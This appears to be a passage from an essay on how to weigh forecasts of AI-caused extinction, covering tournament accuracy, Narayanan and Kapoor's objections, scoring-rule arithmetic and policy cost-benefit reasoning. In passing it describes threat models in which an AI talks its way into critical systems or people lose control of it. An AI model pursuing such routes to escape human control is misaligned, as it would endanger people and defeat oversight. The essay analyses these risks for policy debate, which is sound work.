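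The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Different specialists answered the AI and climate questions, but perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.

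Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that extended the current trend or assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the short-range questions would show whose long-range views to trust. They found no correlation between that accuracy and the long-range views, so the results give no general reason to prefer 3% or 0.38%. However, superforecasters who gave a low risk because they expected slow AI progress should now raise their estimates, though those who thought that people would keep control of even very capable AI need not.

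The institute has since asked questions that separate these reasons. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked its panel about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and it specified how fast AI progresses in many of its risk questions. It has also begun to repeat earlier questions, as in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, so readers can see how the same panel's forecasts change. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030.

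### The case against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a record of good forecasts, but that none of these works for extinction from AI.

People have suggested extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these indicates whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Others have extended the trend in deaths from terrorism, but titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any extrapolation would describe today's AI rather than a far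 more capable one.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that physics gives a usable estimate for asteroids. No comparable theory describes how technology and government will develop. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, we couldn't infer from this whether people could control the result. In Carlsmith's argument, only the rule for multiplying the six probabilities follows from theory, though the whole argument looks like a derivation.

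That leaves judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that tournament participants had given and found ordinary speculation, such as that an AI might talk its way into critical systems, or might go into space for resources and leave the Earth alone. The estimates also varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, while the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave practically zero.

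They suspect the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to study its risks, and forecasting attracts many people from the effective altruism movement, where this fear is common. Under a common scoring rule, there is also no limit to the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure have an incentive to choose a higher number. Even so, *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists several forecasts of exactly zero, mostly from superforecasters.

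Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict AI must justify their numbers. That may be fair in a debate about restrictions, but they have not shown that the estimates are too high overall.

### Two forecasters and a hundred million forecasts

Their most original argument is that a track record cannot show whether someone overestimates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance.

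The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecaster's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The lowest probability G gives, ε, is 0.01. A fraction ε of events have true probabilities below ε, and on those events F's average advantage is proportional to ε. F's average advantage over all events is therefore proportional to ε², or about one part in 10,000.

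Luck affects each score far more than that. Averaging over N forecasts reduces the effect of luck in proportion to 1/√N, so F's advantage becomes clear only when N is around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, F's advantage is proportional to ε³, so N has to be around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so one of them may get easier questions. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, and most of the luck cancels out. A new calculation for this case gives F a 95% chance of outscoring G after roughly 100,000 questions under the logarithmic score. Only about 1,000 of those questions have true probabilities below 1% and affect the comparison. On those, G's forecasts imply ten events, but on average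 only five would happen.

So a tester who chose the right questions could detect this kind of overestimation by a forecaster like G with about a thousand of them. That is a lot, but people could realistically collect that many, unlike a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that it is impossible to detect.

Their other objection to track records is stronger. A forecaster's answers to a thousand questions about coups, bank failures and collapsing dams would show whether they exaggerate small risks in general, but not whether they understand AI. Similarly, a good record on elections would not make a prediction of an alien landing credible. This is the reference class problem again, applied to past forecasts instead of past accidents. The tournament's failure to find a correlation fits this objection well.

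### Choosing without a reliable number

The philosopher Huw Price had already answered a similar objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the lack of objective probabilities is a matter of degree. People who manage risks often have to get rough probabilities from experts' judgement, and they cannot wait for better ones, because doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the *Challenger* launch, which went ahead after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold.

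Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it is a matter of degree, but the difference is large. Analysts who used records of past rockets got estimates for the Shuttle's boosters that differed by a factor of about five. The tournament's AI experts had no comparable record to draw on, and the highest and lowest estimates in the middle half of the group differ by a factor of nearly 50. Price is right that a government has to choose anyway, but that alone doesn't make any particular number a good guide.

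Tetlock defends the use of past cases more directly. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. Tetlock points out that one could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes four years of tournaments on such questions, which American intelligence agencies paid for. Some people were reliably better than others at answering them.

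That success shows that an event can be predictable even if it is the first of its kind. This applies to parts of Carlsmith's chain, such as whether companies will have strong incentives to build a profitable technology, or how governments respond to early warnings. It applies much less to whether people could stop an AI more capable than themselves, because every past contest for control was between humans. Bates's respondents also disagreed most about that step.

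The same work gives a reason not to abandon numbers. In 1961 an American officer, David Gray, helped review the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The reviewers gave the plan a "fair chance", by which Gray meant odds of about three to one against, but readers took the phrase as encouragement. Gray later believed that the vague wording had contributed to the disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom from AI at only 15%.

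World Spirit Sock Puppet's *How do we make uncertainty usable* adds that very few uncertainties reduce to clear frequencies, yet society has found ways to act on them. When investors think a company may go bankrupt, its share price falls and other people change their plans. A reader objected that investors lose money when they are wrong, whereas AI researchers who publish a probability of doom risk very little. That is a good reason not to rely on any one researcher's number, and it explains why the tournament's organisers took so much trouble over incentives.

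How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion and lowers the risk of extinction from AI by a hundredth of its present size. With 8 billion people alive, each expected life saved would cost about $4,000 on the experts' figure of 3%, and about $33,000 on the superforecasters' 0.38%. American regulators commonly accept costs of several million dollars a life, so the programme would be worth the money whichever group is right. It would not be worth the money on the public's answer of 1 in 30 million, which came from a different question format and would put the cost at almost $4 billion a life.

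Narayanan and Kapoor worry about what such arithmetic could justify. Even on the superforecasters' figure, a pause in AI development that cost $10 trillion and halved the risk would save lives at about $660,000 each. They think a government needs much better evidence than this before it restricts what people may do. Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger, because everyone could die if they are wrong. Price suggests that people should take the risk seriously even if it is as low as in commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

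Both can be right, because they are considering different decisions. Price's low threshold is a good reason to investigate a danger and prepare for it, and 0.38% is 38,000 times higher than that threshold. But this is not evidence that a pause would halve the risk, and that figure has even less support than the estimate of the risk itself. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions would probably make things worse, but a reader of their essay replied that if the uncertainty is as deep as they say, they can't be confident of that either. They recommend policies that help across the whole range of estimates, including when the risk is negligible, and the reader wanted those policies to work if the risk is high too.

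Finding such policies requires knowing what a catastrophe depends on. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki trace separate routes to extinction, such as misuse, loss of control and reckless competition, and ask what would have to fail at each stage. They give no probability of extinction. On one route, an AI causes harm, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and the survivors cannot recover. Evidence for one stage is not evidence for the next. For example, showing that an AI could shut down a country's banks would not show that it could kill people on every continent.

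They also reject a single formula for all the routes. People might gradually hand decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back, without any disaster that would satisfy Carlsmith's fourth premise. A government cannot work out how much to spend from a list of routes and barriers, and it still needs a rough idea of how likely each barrier is to fail before it can choose which to strengthen first. But some comparisons require very little information about probabilities. In Carlsmith's chain, a safeguard that halves the probability of any one premise, and leaves the others unchanged, halves the final risk, whether that risk started at 1% or 40%.
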